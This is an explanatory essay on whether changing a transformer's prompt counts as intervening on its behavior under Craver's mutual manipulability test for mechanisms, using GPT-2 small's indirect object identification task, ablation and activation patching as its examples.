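# Whether changing a prompt intervenes on a transformer's behavior or only on its inputs

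## Prompt contrasts and the two-way test for parts of a mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does in terms of its internal parts. One common experiment is the prompt contrast, in which they give a language model two or more prompts that differ in a chosen respect, such as a single word, and compare the model's internal activity across prompts. Parts whose activity differs become candidates for the mechanism behind the behavior under study.

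The best-known philosophical test for whether something is part of a mechanism comes from the philosopher Carl Craver, who drew it from neuroscience. Changing the part should change the behavior, and changing the behavior should change the part. Researchers can change a part of a language model almost at will. It is less clear whether a prompt contrast changes the behavior, because it changes the model's input, which is not obviously the same as changing what the model does.

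### One forward pass

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and scores every token that might come next. (Tokens are the units of text that the model works with, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks.) Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) describe the computation stage by stage in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The model first converts each token of the prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to every list. At any stage, the list at a token's position is the sum of its embedding and everything the layers so far have added.

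Attention heads and neurons add to the running total. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones, gathers information from them in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the running total at that position. Neurons sit in a separate part of the layer, the feed-forward block, which handles each position on its own. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the running total, then adds its own fixed pattern to the total, scaled by that number. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still use as a standard model to study, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all.

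After the last layer, the model turns the running total at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves them unchanged. If "Mary" has the logit *a* and "John" the logit *b*, the model makes "Mary" e^(*a* − *b*) times as probable as "John".

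To write a longer text, the model runs again with the chosen token added to the prompt, so the output of one forward pass becomes part of the input to the next. Within a single pass, influence runs only one way, from the prompt up through the layers to the logits.

### John, Mary and the repeated name

The natural next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small arrives at this answer. They named the task indirect object identification, after the grammatical role of the missing name. A simple way to solve it is to find the names so far, drop any that has occurred twice, and give the one that is left. Researchers have continued to use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it partly because a one-token answer makes success easy to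 score.

Wang and colleagues measured the behavior as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, with varying names, places and objects, they found an average difference of 3.56 in favor of the right name. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3 percent of the sentences, but its average probability was only 49 percent because the model also assigns probability to words that are neither name. The logit difference leaves out those other words and compares only the two names.

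A prompt contrast requires a second sentence to compare with this one, such as the same sentence with the second "John" replaced by a third name: "When John and Mary went to the store, Alex gave a drink to". Only one word has changed and the grammar is the same, but no name occurs twice. Alex might have given the drink to either John or Mary, so the logit difference should on average fall to near zero. *APP* (2025), which presents a faster way of searching for relevant heads, gives this substitution as its example. Wang and colleagues replaced all the names with three unrelated ones.

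Another contrast prompt, used by Zhang and Nanda (2023) in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, replaces the second "John" with "Mary", which makes "John" the right answer and reverses the sign of the difference. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, list such substitutions and show that the choice affects which components stand out. Substituting a third name reveals components that depend on a name being repeated at all, while replacing one of the two names with the other reveals components that track which person is the recipient and where that name appears.

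A researcher can run the model on both prompts in a pair and record the activity of every head and neuron without changing anything in the network.

Ablation removes a component's contribution and lets the rest of the pass run without it. The crudest way is to set the component's output to zero, but later layers can depend on its usual level of activity, and Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results. They instead replaced the output with its average over the three-name sentences. This removes what varies from sentence to sentence, such as which name a head is passing along, and keeps what is constant, such as the fact that it is passing along a name.

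In activation patching, the researcher replaces a component's activity on one prompt with the activity it had on another. Suppose the researcher runs the John sentence and saves every component's activity, then runs the Alex sentence twice, the second time with one head's activity overwritten by its saved value. If the logit difference climbs back toward its level on the John sentence, that head carries information that affects the choice of name. The researcher can also patch activity from the Alex run into the John run, but Heimersheim and Nanda warn against treating the two directions as equivalent. Patching into the Alex run shows which activity is enough to restore the behavior, while the reverse shows which activity is necessary to keep it.

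### Craver's criterion

Craver set out his test in *Explaining the Brain* (2007). In the literature the book belongs to, a mechanism is a collection of parts whose organized activity is responsible for some phenomenon, so identifying a mechanism starts with specifying the phenomenon. According to Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, there are mechanisms for the things that worms do, but no mechanism of a worm. Likewise, GPT-2 small as such has no mechanism, though its preference for "Mary" may well have one. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) makes the related point that, on philosophical accounts of mechanism, it is a mistake in AI research to treat the study of inner workings as opposed to the study of outward behavior.

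All 144 attention heads are parts of GPT-2 small. Plenty of them may have nothing to do with Mary. Craver's term for the relation that the others have to the behavior is constitutive relevance, and mutual manipulability is the criterion for it. Let S be the whole system and ψ the thing it does, and let X be a part and φ the thing that the part does. As Craver and colleagues restate the 2007 version, X's φ-ing is constitutively relevant to S's ψ-ing if these conditions hold:

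- X is a part of S.
- CR1 (bottom-up): when an ideal intervention sets φ to a value φ₁, ψ takes the value f(φ₁).
- CR2 (top-down): when an ideal intervention sets ψ to a value ψ₁, φ takes the value g(ψ₁).

The letters f and g mean only that one value depends on the other in some regular way. The term "ideal intervention" is more demanding. It goes back to James Woodward, a philosopher of causation, and Schindler (2013), in *Mechanistic explanation*, quotes Craver's version, in which an ideal intervention on φ with respect to ψ changes ψ, if at all, only through the change in φ. Overwriting the output of one attention head comes very close to this, because the rest of the pass changes only where the head's new output affects it. CR2 reverses the requirement, so an intervention on the behavior may affect the head only through the change in the behavior. Several philosophers deny that anyone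 could intervene in this way on a behavior with respect to its own parts.

Craver offered mutual manipulability as a sufficient condition. A component that passes in both directions belongs to the mechanism, and one that fails in both does not. Craver and colleagues say the criterion leaves the matter open when a component passes in only one direction. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, object that Craver's book is stricter, since it sometimes excludes a candidate for failing in only one direction. Their example is blood flow in the brain, which changes while people perform mental tasks. Craver excludes it from the mechanism on the grounds that preventing the increase would not prevent anyone from performing the task.

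### Touching a worm on the head

The two directions come from laboratory practice. *Interlevel experiments and multilevel mechanisms in the neuroscience of memory* (Craver, 2002) sorts neuroscientists' experiments into activation, interference and additive strategies. Craver's later work with Glennan and Povich illustrates much the same division with the roundworm *C. elegans*, which backs away when touched on the head. Sensory neurons, including ALML, turn the touch into an electrical signal, which travels through intermediate networks to the neurons that drive the muscles.

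In a bottom-up inhibitory experiment, the experimenter removes or silences ALML, touches the worm's head, and watches whether the worm still reverses. In a bottom-up excitatory experiment, the experimenter skips the touch, delivers current directly to ALML, and watches whether the worm reverses. In a top-down activation experiment, the experimenter touches the head and records from ALML while the worm reverses. Each experiment has a fairly natural counterpart in work on transformers.

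| Experiment | In the worm | In the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom-up inhibition | Silence ALML, touch the worm's head, see whether it backs away | Ablate an attention head, run the John sentence, see whether the logit difference falls |
| Bottom-up stimulation | Drive ALML with current, see whether the worm backs away | Patch an attention head's activity from the John run into the Alex run, see whether the logit difference rises |
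| Top-down activation | Touch the worm's head, record from ALML as it backs away | Run the John sentence, record the attention head, compare with the Alex sentence |

The comparison of ablation with inhibition is the least contentious; Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, also compare targeted ablation with the study of brain lesions. Patching matches stimulation less closely, because the experimenter applies current to ALML in a worm that nothing has touched, whereas the patched network is already processing a sentence about Alex. Craver and colleagues count the top-down inhibitory experiment as the control condition for top-down activation. The Alex sentence serves as that control, though a full sentence with one name changed is perhaps closer to touching the worm somewhere else than to leaving it alone.

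Some researchers have deliberately borrowed the top-down design from brain science. To find the brain regions people use to think about other minds, neuroscientists compare activity during stories in which someone holds a false belief with activity during stories about pictures that contain false information. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) describes this procedure, called functional localization, and applies a version of it to language models. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) combines it with a bottom-up experiment. Across 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, the researchers used contrasts to pick out units, ablated them, and compared the damage with that from ablating random units or the least active ones. This appears to cover both directions of Craver's test.

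### What the experimenter set

Let P be the name in the second clause of the sentence, H the activity of some attention head, and D the difference between the two logits. In an ablation, the researcher sets H and measures D, while in a prompt contrast, the researcher sets P and measures H, usually along with D. CR2 requires an experiment in which someone sets the behavior and measures H. The question is therefore whether changing P counts as changing the behavior in the sense CR2 requires, or only as changing one of its causes.

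A prompt contrast is an intervention on P by any ordinary standard, because the researcher put the word "Alex" in the prompt. Whether it is an intervention on anything more remains in dispute. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts statistics computed from ordinary forward passes as evidence of association, and reserves the word "intervention" for methods that modify the pass itself, such as patching and ablation. Under this classification, recording H under two prompts is only observation, which is a fair description of what happened inside the network, where nobody altered anything.

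D cannot be the whole behavior here. A researcher could change D directly by adding 3 to the logit of "Mary" after the last layer. This would raise D by 3 without changing any head's activity, because every head has already run by then. If the behavior were only D, CR2 would fail for every component of every transformer. Anyone who thinks that a prompt contrast manipulates the behavior must therefore mean more by "behavior" than D.

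On the broad view in Craver's book, an experimenter intervenes on a system's behavior by supplying the conditions under which the system regularly produces it. Baumgartner and Casini hold that touching a worm changes only the input to its behavior, and that changing the behavior itself would take something like rewiring its brain. The closest equivalent in a transformer would be changing the weights, the learned numbers that determine what each head and neuron computes.

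A laboratory that has ablated an attention head and recorded it under two prompts has, on Craver's view, run both halves of the test. If Baumgartner and Casini are right, it has run only CR1, the ablation half, and the recordings show that the head responds to a word. That is worth knowing, but the other half of the test seems not to have been run, and mutual manipulability gives no verdict from CR1 alone.

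Craver meant bottom-up and top-down experiments together to separate a mechanism's components from background conditions. Without the top-down half, bottom-up experiments also pick out whatever a network needs for almost any text. Zhang and Nanda mention that GPT-2's first feed-forward block, for example, has a large influence on the output whatever the task. Prompt contrasts seem to do little to exclude such background conditions, since replacing "John" with "Alex" also changes that block's activity.

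## What the behavior is: an episode, a capacity or a pattern over many prompts

"The behavior" of GPT-2 small on the John and Mary sentences can mean an episode, a capacity or a pattern. An episode is one run on one sentence, in which the model gives "Mary" a higher logit than "John". A capacity is the mapping from prompts to outputs, which the model has even when nobody is running it. A pattern is an average of a chosen metric over a chosen set of prompts, like the average logit difference that Wang and colleagues measured. Whether a new prompt changes the behavior depends partly on which of these someone means.

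### Four rows of a very long table

A language model computes a fixed function of its input. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) defines a model as a function from sequences of tokens to sequences of logits. We can picture this function as a table with a row for every possible prompt. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and accepts up to 1,024 of them, so its table has more than 10^4,800 rows. Here are four of them, with invented values. The last column shows their values after a hypothetical edit to the weights that makes the model favor whichever name has occurred twice.

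| Prompt | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" | The same after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | 3.4 | −3.4 |
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | 3.8 | −3.8 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| When John and Mary went to the store, Alex gave a drink to | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A researcher who runs the first prompt and then the fourth moves from one row of the table to another. The difference falls from 3.4 to 0.2, but the table doesn't change, because the value in the fourth row was already 0.2 before anyone ran that prompt. Running the first prompt again gives 3.4, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Editing the weights, by contrast, changes the values in the table. The first prompt now gives −3.4 and will keep doing so until someone edits the weights again.

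An ablation works like a temporary edit to the network. While a head's output is fixed at its average, every prompt passes through a slightly different network, so the output for any prompt can change. Some changes to the weights make little difference to a given task, though. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) recounts how Tigges and colleagues followed the circuit for indirect object identification (the subnetwork mostly responsible for performing the task) through the training of the Pythia models. The algorithm stayed stable even as individual components fluctuated.

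Episodes are much easier to change than capacities. A copy of GPT-2 small on a disk has all of its rows but no episodes. Running the first prompt starts an episode in which the model prefers "Mary". The preference nearly disappears with the fourth prompt and reverses with the third. The researcher is replacing one episode with another, since an episode can't be changed once it is over. But in a transformer the replacement can be very close to the original. The first and fourth prompts both begin "When John and Mary went to the store", and each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the model's computation over those words is the same in both runs. The runs don't diverge until the name in the second clause.

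A pattern depends on the model, the set of prompts and the metric, so changing any of the three can change its measured value. Scoring each of the first three prompts by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one gives an average of 3.4. Leaving out the second prompt lowers the average to 3.2, although the model has not changed. The choice of metric matters at least as much. GPT-2 small looks nearly perfect on Wang and colleagues' sentences by success rate, but much weaker by average probability. Conversely, an edit to the model that raised the first score by 0.3 and lowered the third by 0.3 would change the capacity but leave the average at 3.4. A researcher who compares a set of John sentences with a set of Alex sentences is measuring two patterns that the model already has.

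### What philosophers take a phenomenon to be

Craver's book can support more than one of these readings. Kaiser and Krickel (2016), in *The Metaphysics of Constitutive Mechanistic Phenomena*, point out that Craver describes a phenomenon in one passage as a "complex input–output relationship", which sounds like a capacity, and in another as an acting entity, which sounds like an episode. Craver also calls phenomena multifaceted, meaning that a full description covers the conditions under which a phenomenon occurs, fails to occur or is modified, which no single run could supply.

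Kaiser and Krickel think a phenomenon is primarily a particular episode, in which an object is engaged in some event, process or state. Examples are one muscle fiber contracting or one rat finding its way through a maze. In their view, the truth of general statements like "muscles contract when a certain stimulus is present" depends on particular cases.

Their argument against capacities relies on an account they share with Craver, on which a mechanism consists of objects that are actually doing things, and operates while the phenomenon is going on. They give the example of a fragile glass. The glass is fragile because the bonds between its molecules would break easily. That explanation doesn't describe a mechanism at work, but an explanation of what happened when the glass broke does, because it describes bonds breaking. Similarly, an attention head passes "Mary" along only while the model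 is running. Between runs there are just weights, which determine what the head would do with a given prompt. This suggests that recordings of a head's activity help to explain episodes, while an explanation of the capacity would have to refer to the weights.

They also reject the idea that a phenomenon is simply an input plus an output. If it were, the mechanism would operate between the two parts of the phenomenon and be related to them by ordinary causation. The same input and output could also occur without the usual process in between. Neuroscientists who study the action potential, the electrical signal that travels along a neuron, want to explain the pattern of voltage as well as what triggers it and how it affects the next cell.

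Glennan (2017), in *The New Mechanical Philosophy*, also favors the particular case. He holds that mechanisms exist at particular places and times and that no two are exactly alike, though scientists' models of them are general. Craver, reviewing the book for the British Society for the Philosophy of Science, identifies its nominalism, the view that the world is fundamentally made of particulars, as its central controversial claim. According to Glennan, things belong to the same kind when the same model can represent them. If so, every run of GPT-2 small has its own mechanism, and "the circuit for indirect object identification" is a model that researchers apply to many of these mechanisms. This view allows for a mechanism that operates only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition, associated with Glennan, that omits regularity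 to allow for such cases.

The encyclopedia also shows that the other reading is still in use, since it describes mechanisms as explaining "some capacity or behavior of a whole". Kaiser and Krickel accept that scientists sometimes explain capacities, but maintain that biologists' mechanistic explanations are of processes, such as a muscle's contraction. That seems less true of people who study language models. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) want explanations of how networks generalize, that is, how they use regularities in their training data to handle new inputs, so even a complete explanation of one run would not be enough.

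### Touching the worm and rewiring it

In their later version of the theory, Craver and colleagues represent a phenomenon as a process that leads from an input to an output. Baumgartner and Casini take this to mean that the phenomenon is the way the output's values depend on the input's values. When a touch on the head makes the worm back away, the values of the input and output change, but the dependence between them stays the same. To change the dependence, an experimenter would have to make the same inputs lead to different outputs, which would require a change in the causal structure, hence the rewiring.

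In terms of the table, the touch selects a row, while the rewiring changes one. If anything, the argument is stronger for a transformer, because a prompt leaves the weights unchanged, whereas animals can get used to being touched, so one touch may well affect how the worm responds to the next. Even instructions in a prompt only select another row of the full table, though they seem to change the mapping for whatever follows them.

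The argument seems correct if a phenomenon is an input-output relation, but experimenters ordinarily study something that happens. In the top-down experiment, as Craver and colleagues describe it, the researcher records from the worm's neuron while the phenomenon unfolds. An episode, such as one worm backing away, can go on for a second or two while an electrode picks up a signal, but an input-output relation cannot. Baumgartner and Casini did not invent the reading they criticize, since Craver and colleagues also speak of a level of input-output relations, but that reading does not fit the experiments very well.

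A capacity also does not fit CR2, the top-down half of Craver's test, which requires someone to set the behavior to a value. The value of a capacity would be an entire table of prompts and outputs. Fixing that table would not determine what any attention head does, because a head does nothing until the model has a prompt, and what it does then depends on the prompt. CR2 therefore needs a behavior that has a value on each run.

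On the capacity reading, the two halves of the test would also be about different things. Ablating a head changes the rows, whereas a prompt contrast compares two rows without changing them. On the episode reading, both experiments are about what the model does on a given run, which the researcher alters by ablating a head in one case and by changing the text in the other.

Baumgartner and Casini raise a difficulty for treating the behavior as an episode. Woodward's notion of an intervention applies to variables, which can take different values on different occasions, and not to events that happen exactly once. They conclude that the "events" in Craver and colleagues' theory must be types, such as pedaling, which have many instances. Someone who favors episodes can accept this and treat the behavior as a variable with one value per run. Its values might be "prefers the name that occurred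 once", "prefers the repeated name" and "has no clear preference". Replacing "John" with "Alex" changes the value without any change to the weights. One could still argue that the researcher intervened only on a cause of the behavior, but not on the grounds that changing the behavior requires rewiring. That requirement comes from defining the phenomenon as a relation. Baumgartner and Casini's own preferred theory does not define it that way, since it requires instances of a phenomenon to have parts in space and time.

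### How interpretability researchers specify a behavior

In practice, researchers specify a behavior by defining a task. Shi and colleagues define a task as a dataset of inputs and correct answers, plus a score. One of their examples uses prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19". The score compares the probability the model gives to years after 1973 with the probability it gives to earlier years. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes a task as an observable behavior with three parts: a distribution over prompts, a rule that determines the right answer to each, and a measure of success. Both definitions treat a behavior as a pattern over many prompts.

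Researchers make claims about episodes, patterns and capacities, and each kind needs different evidence. "On this sentence, this head passed along the name Mary" is a claim about an episode, and one prompt contrast with some patching may be enough to support it. "Ablating these heads lowers the logit difference by 2 on average" is a claim about a pattern, so it needs a set of prompts. "GPT-2 small finds the recipient by dropping the repeated name" is most naturally a claim about a capacity. It extends to untested sentences, so it needs evidence that the tested prompts are a fair sample of the rest.

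A circuit can match a model's average performance over many prompts without matching its behavior on each one. To test whether a circuit accounts for a task, researchers typically keep the circuit running, replace the activity of everything outside it, and compare the score with that of the full model. Suppose the model and the circuit each get 90 out of 100 prompts right, but fail on different prompts. Their accuracy over the full set is identical, but on the ten prompts where only the circuit fails, the model scores 100 percent and the circuit scores zero. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) states that a circuit that is faithful on a distribution of prompts is also faithful, to the same tolerance, on any subset of them, but this does not follow when the comparison is between average scores.

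Recent tests have given poor support for inferring a capacity from a pattern. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers usually build one dataset for a task and interpret the resulting circuit as the mechanism for that task. Its researchers made several variants of each task that kept the relation between input and output but changed surface features, such as how many people a sentence mentions. They found a circuit for each variant from 600 prompts and tested it on 200 held-out prompts from each of the other variants. The circuits often failed on these other variants. When two circuits failed in both directions, their most important connections had a median overlap of 0.45 (the number in both circuits divided by the number in either), compared with about 0.55 for pairs that transferred in at least one direction. For circuits of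 equal size, this means sharing roughly 62 percent of these connections instead of 71 percent. The difference is modest, so sharing most of these connections evidently does not guarantee that a circuit will work on another variant.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports a sharper split in GPT-2 small. The researchers found circuits for individual sentences in a subject-verb agreement task, where the model has to match a verb to its subject. Circuits for sentences built from the same template overlapped substantially, while circuits for different templates had almost nothing in common. Circuits also depended on the template in indirect object identification and in the task with the years. If these results are right, different rows of the table depend on different parts of the network, and there may be no one mechanism for the whole capacity, even though a person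 would call agreement a single ability.

One approach starts with single episodes and builds up from them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds a separate circuit for each of 1,000 training inputs per task. It pairs every input with a minimally altered one that has a different answer, so each circuit depends on a contrast between two prompts. It then defines the task's circuit as the components that appear in at least a certain share of the single-input circuits. The model and the inputs determine how often a component appears, but the researchers choose the threshold, so a head that appears in 60 percent of the single-input circuits is in the task's circuit at a threshold of 50 percent but not at 70 percent.

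Comparing prompts also helps explain a capacity, even if it leaves the capacity unchanged. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends studying edge cases and patterns of breakdown instead of just measuring how often a model succeeds. The Alex sentence is one such case. Testing only John sentences could not show that the preference for "Mary" depends on a repeated name.

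## The claim that setting off a behavior manipulates it, and the argument against

Craver holds that supplying the conditions under which a system regularly does something counts as intervening on what it does. The claim appears in *Explaining the Brain*, on a page that Craver and colleagues reproduce, with a nerve cell as the example. The input is a stimulus to the preceding cell, plus the many other conditions that a methods section would list, and the output is an electrical signal.

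By Craver's standard, anyone who runs the John sentence through GPT-2 small has intervened on its preference for "Mary". The conditions for this behavior are little more than the weights and the prompt, and they produce it very regularly, since the model almost always favors the right name.

Craver also mentions deprivation experiments, which inhibit the behavior of the whole and look for changes in the parts, but leaves them aside because they are so rare in neuroscience. They are easy to do with language models: the Alex sentence removes most of the preference while every attention head still runs.

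All this fits how people ordinarily talk. A doctor who wants to see how a heart behaves under strain puts the patient on a treadmill, and few people would say the doctor had changed only the treadmill and not the heart's behavior. The difficulty is explaining how a change to the whole can change a part when the part's activity is included in the whole's activity.

### Hal's tennis match

Craver and Bechtel (2007), in *Top-down causation without top-down causes*, explain such cases by dividing them into two parts. In one example, a man named Hal starts a tennis match and his muscle cells soon take up more glucose. This happens through ordinary steps, although it sounds as if the match itself acted on the cells. Nerve signals make the muscles contract, which uses up ATP, a molecule that supplies cells with energy, and turns it into ADP. The extra ADP allows the reactions that break down glucose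 to proceed.

The activity where nerves meet muscles is also part of playing tennis. "Playing tennis made Hal's cells use more glucose" therefore combines two facts: this activity is part of the playing, and it causes changes in the cells. Craver and Bechtel call the result a mechanistically mediated effect. All of the causation is between things at the same level. They call the relation between levels constitution, meaning that what happens at the lower level makes up what happens at the higher one.

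A part can move with a whole without being involved in this way. In their other example, Ignatius pushes a hot dog cart to a street corner. The cart's movement doesn't cause the hot dogs to move, because moving a loaded cart already includes moving its contents. The hot dogs are merely carried, whereas the match changes what Hal's cells do.

The same analysis works for the John and Mary sentences. In outline, Wang and colleagues' explanation is that some heads detect a repeated name, and later heads use this information to copy the other name to the end of the sentence. When the second clause says "John" instead of "Alex", an early head responds to the repetition. This response is part of how the model finds the answer, and it also helps cause a later head to copy "Mary". So "setting off the behavior changed the later head" describes one part of the behavior changing and affecting another.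 The prompt also changes the early head, but that change is itself part of the change in the behavior.

On this analysis, a prompt contrast can manipulate a behavior, and the parts can change as a result, without the whole acting on its own parts. But the analysis requires already knowing which parts belong to the mechanism, which is what the experiment was meant to find out. Swapping "John" for "Alex" changes the activity of many heads, some of which may have no effect on the choice of name. Without that knowledge, an experimenter can't tell which heads were enlisted and which were merely carried along.

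In *Explicating Top-Down Causation Using Networks and Dynamics*, Bechtel (2016) concedes that the earlier paper did not adequately specify when things make up a higher-level mechanism, and proposes identifying mechanisms with modules in a network. This is harder to apply to a transformer than to a brain, because every head can affect every head in later layers through the residual stream. A plain wiring diagram of GPT-2 small would show no clusters, so any modules would have to be identified by how strongly the heads affect one another.

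### Woodward's four conditions

CR2, the top-down half of Craver's test, asks for more than manipulation in the ordinary sense. It asks for an ideal intervention. Craver words the definition a little differently from Woodward, but Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (2016), point out that whatever meets Craver's version also meets Woodward's. Kistler (2025), in *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, quotes Woodward's four conditions in full. Let I be what the experimenter does, X what the experimenter means to change, and Y what the experimenter watches for an effect. Then, with names added here for convenience, I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if these conditions hold:

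- **Cause:** I causes X.
- **Switch:** at some values of I, X depends only on I and no longer on its other causes.
- **No bypass:** every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
- **Independence:** I is statistically independent of any cause of Y that lies on a path that does not go through X.

A drug trial shows why these conditions are needed. Suppose a coin toss decides who takes the drug. The toss must determine who takes it regardless of what the patients would have preferred, it must not affect their recovery except through the drug, and it must not happen to put all the younger patients in one group. The control group gets a placebo because receiving a pill can itself make people feel better, so without one the toss could affect recovery in a way that doesn't depend on the drug.

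Let I be the researcher's choice of a name for the second clause, and let Y be the activity of one attention head. X can be either the name in the prompt or the behavior, treated as a variable with one value per run.

| Condition | X is the name in the prompt | X is the behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Met: the choice puts the name there | Met: a different name brings about a different episode |
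| Switch | Met: nothing else decides which name is there | Met only if the other words and the network stay the same |
| No bypass | Met: the choice can reach the head only through the text | Not met: the name reaches the head without going through the behavior as a whole |
| Independence | Met if the rest of the sentence does not vary with the name | Not met: the name's embedding varies with the choice and affects the head |

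The claim about the prompt is very well supported, better than similar claims in most sciences, because the model receives only tokens. Careless design can still break independence, for instance if all the John sentences take place in stores and all the Alex sentences in parks. The result also depends on describing X as the name. If X is "whether a name occurs twice", the swap to "Alex" also introduces a new name, and a head might respond to that.

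The switch condition is a minor problem for the behavior. Even with "John" in place, the preference depends on the verb and on whether anyone has ablated a head, so the researcher has to meet the condition by fixing the whole prompt and leaving the network alone. There is no similar fix for the no-bypass condition, which requires the name to affect the head only through the behavior. The behavior would have to change before the head responded during the forward pass, which is impossible if the head's activity is part of the behavior.

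### The argument in three premises

The case against Craver's answer can be put in three premises, which Craver and colleagues set out on their critics' behalf. For an attention head they come to this:

1. The head's activity is part of the behavior.
2. CR2 requires an ideal intervention on the behavior with respect to the head.
3. If the head's activity is part of the behavior, nobody can carry out an ideal intervention on the behavior with respect to the head.

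So no head that is part of the behavior can meet CR2, even though those are the heads the test is supposed to find.

How serious this problem is depends on whether mutual manipulability is necessary for constitutive relevance or only sufficient. Baumgartner and Gebharter read it as both necessary and sufficient. On that reading, nothing is ever constitutively relevant to anything, so there are no mechanisms to find. If it is only sufficient, as Craver holds, there may still be many mechanisms, but the test can never confirm that something belongs to one.

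The things that can respond to a clean intervention tend to be effects of a behavior rather than parts of it. After GPT-2 small has chosen "Mary", the researcher can add "John" to the text instead and run the model again. The heads will respond to the substituted word in the new pass, so this is an excellent intervention on which word gets written, with respect to those heads. But their activity comes after the choice, so ablating them then cannot change that choice, and they would fail the bottom-up half of the test.

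### Supervenience and the three diagrams

Baumgartner and Gebharter defend the third premise by appealing to supervenience. A behavior supervenes on the activities of its parts if the behavior cannot change unless at least one of those activities changes. A part's activity may still change without changing the behavior.

For the John and Alex sentences, supervenience follows from how a transformer works. Both sentences end with "to", in the same position, so the running total there begins with the same embedding. Only attention heads move information from one position to another. The model's scores for the next word can therefore differ between the two sentences only if at least one attention head adds something different at the last position.

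Suppose a researcher does something, I, that changes the behavior. By supervenience, I also changes the activity of at least one head. So I is a cause of both changes, and Baumgartner and Gebharter consider the three ways this could happen.

| Diagram | Causal paths | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A | I → behavior → head | The whole would have to cause the activity of its own part |
| B | I → head → behavior | The part would have to cause the whole, and I would reach the head before the behavior |
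| C | I → behavior, and separately I → head | The path to the head does not go through the behavior |

Only diagram A has the shape that CR2 needs, but it conflicts with the widely shared view that constitution is not a kind of causation. It also fits badly with how a transformer works. If a researcher ablated every layer from the fifth onward, the preference for "Mary" would presumably collapse, yet a head in the third layer would do exactly what it did before, because later layers don't affect earlier ones within a forward pass. If the behavior as a whole were acting on that head, destroying most of the behavior should change what the head does.

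Diagram B has the same problem with constitution. Even if we allowed parts to cause their wholes, the diagram would show an intervention on the head, which is the bottom-up experiment.

That leaves diagram C, in which I is a common cause. Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate it with the mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when something touches them. The touch makes certain cells release potassium, the pressure in the cells drops, and their tissue collapses. According to this diagram, touching the plant causes both the movement and the release of potassium, so the touch is not an intervention on the movement with respect to the potassium. A prompt would likewise be a common cause of the model's preference and of the activity in its heads.

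One possible way out is to find an I that changes the behavior through other heads and leaves the head under test alone, since supervenience guarantees only that some head changes, not that any particular one does. This could count as an ideal intervention with respect to that head, but it would not satisfy CR2, which requires the head to change.

The argument also applies to some bottom-up interventions. Baumgartner and Gebharter allow bottom-up interventions, but they mean ones that change a part without changing the whole. CR1, the bottom-up half of the test, requires the behavior to change. If the head's activity is part of the behavior, then an ablation that changes both fits diagram C with the roles reversed. This isn't a problem in practice, because researchers record the difference between two logits, which comes after the head and doesn't contain it. An ablation is therefore a valid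 intervention on the head with respect to the logits.

A natural move is to apply the same remedy at the other end and treat the top-down experiment as an intervention on the input. *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (Harinen 2014) explores the problem with top-down interventions, and Craver and colleagues later drew on Harinen's work to propose a fourth diagram, which runs through the input.

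### The ban on causes between levels

Another version of the argument does not rely on supervenience. In Woodward's theory, if an ideal intervention on X changes Y, then X is a cause of Y. A head that passed both halves of Craver's test would therefore be both a cause and an effect of the behavior. But Craver denies that parts and wholes cause each other. In *Saving the Mutual Manipulability Account of Constitutive Relevance*, Krickel summarizes the complaint that Craver's account uses a theory of causation to spell out a relation that is not supposed to be causal.

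In *Why There Isn't Inter-Level Causation in Mechanisms*, Romero (2015) presents the problem as three claims that appear inconsistent: Woodward's theory of causation, mutual manipulability, and the incoherence of causation between levels. Romero looks for an interpretation on which the conflict is only apparent. Bert Leuridan, whose 2012 proposal Baumgartner and Gebharter discuss, instead rejects the third claim and treats constitutive relevance as causation that runs in both directions.

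Baumgartner and Gebharter agree that this removes the contradiction, since diagram A then becomes available for CR2 and diagram B for CR1. But it also creates a causal loop between the whole and each of its parts, with influence passing both ways instantly. Biologists are used to feedback, but feedback takes time. A single forward pass of a transformer has no loops, so this proposal would add one for every relevant head.

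### How far the premises hold up

Whether a head's activity is part of the behavior depends on what counts as the behavior. If the behavior were only the difference between the logits, the first premise would be false and a clean intervention would be easy, but no head would respond to the intervention. If the behavior is the whole episode, the first premise is true of every head in the mechanism, and a clean intervention is impossible. CR2 as written therefore fails on both readings.

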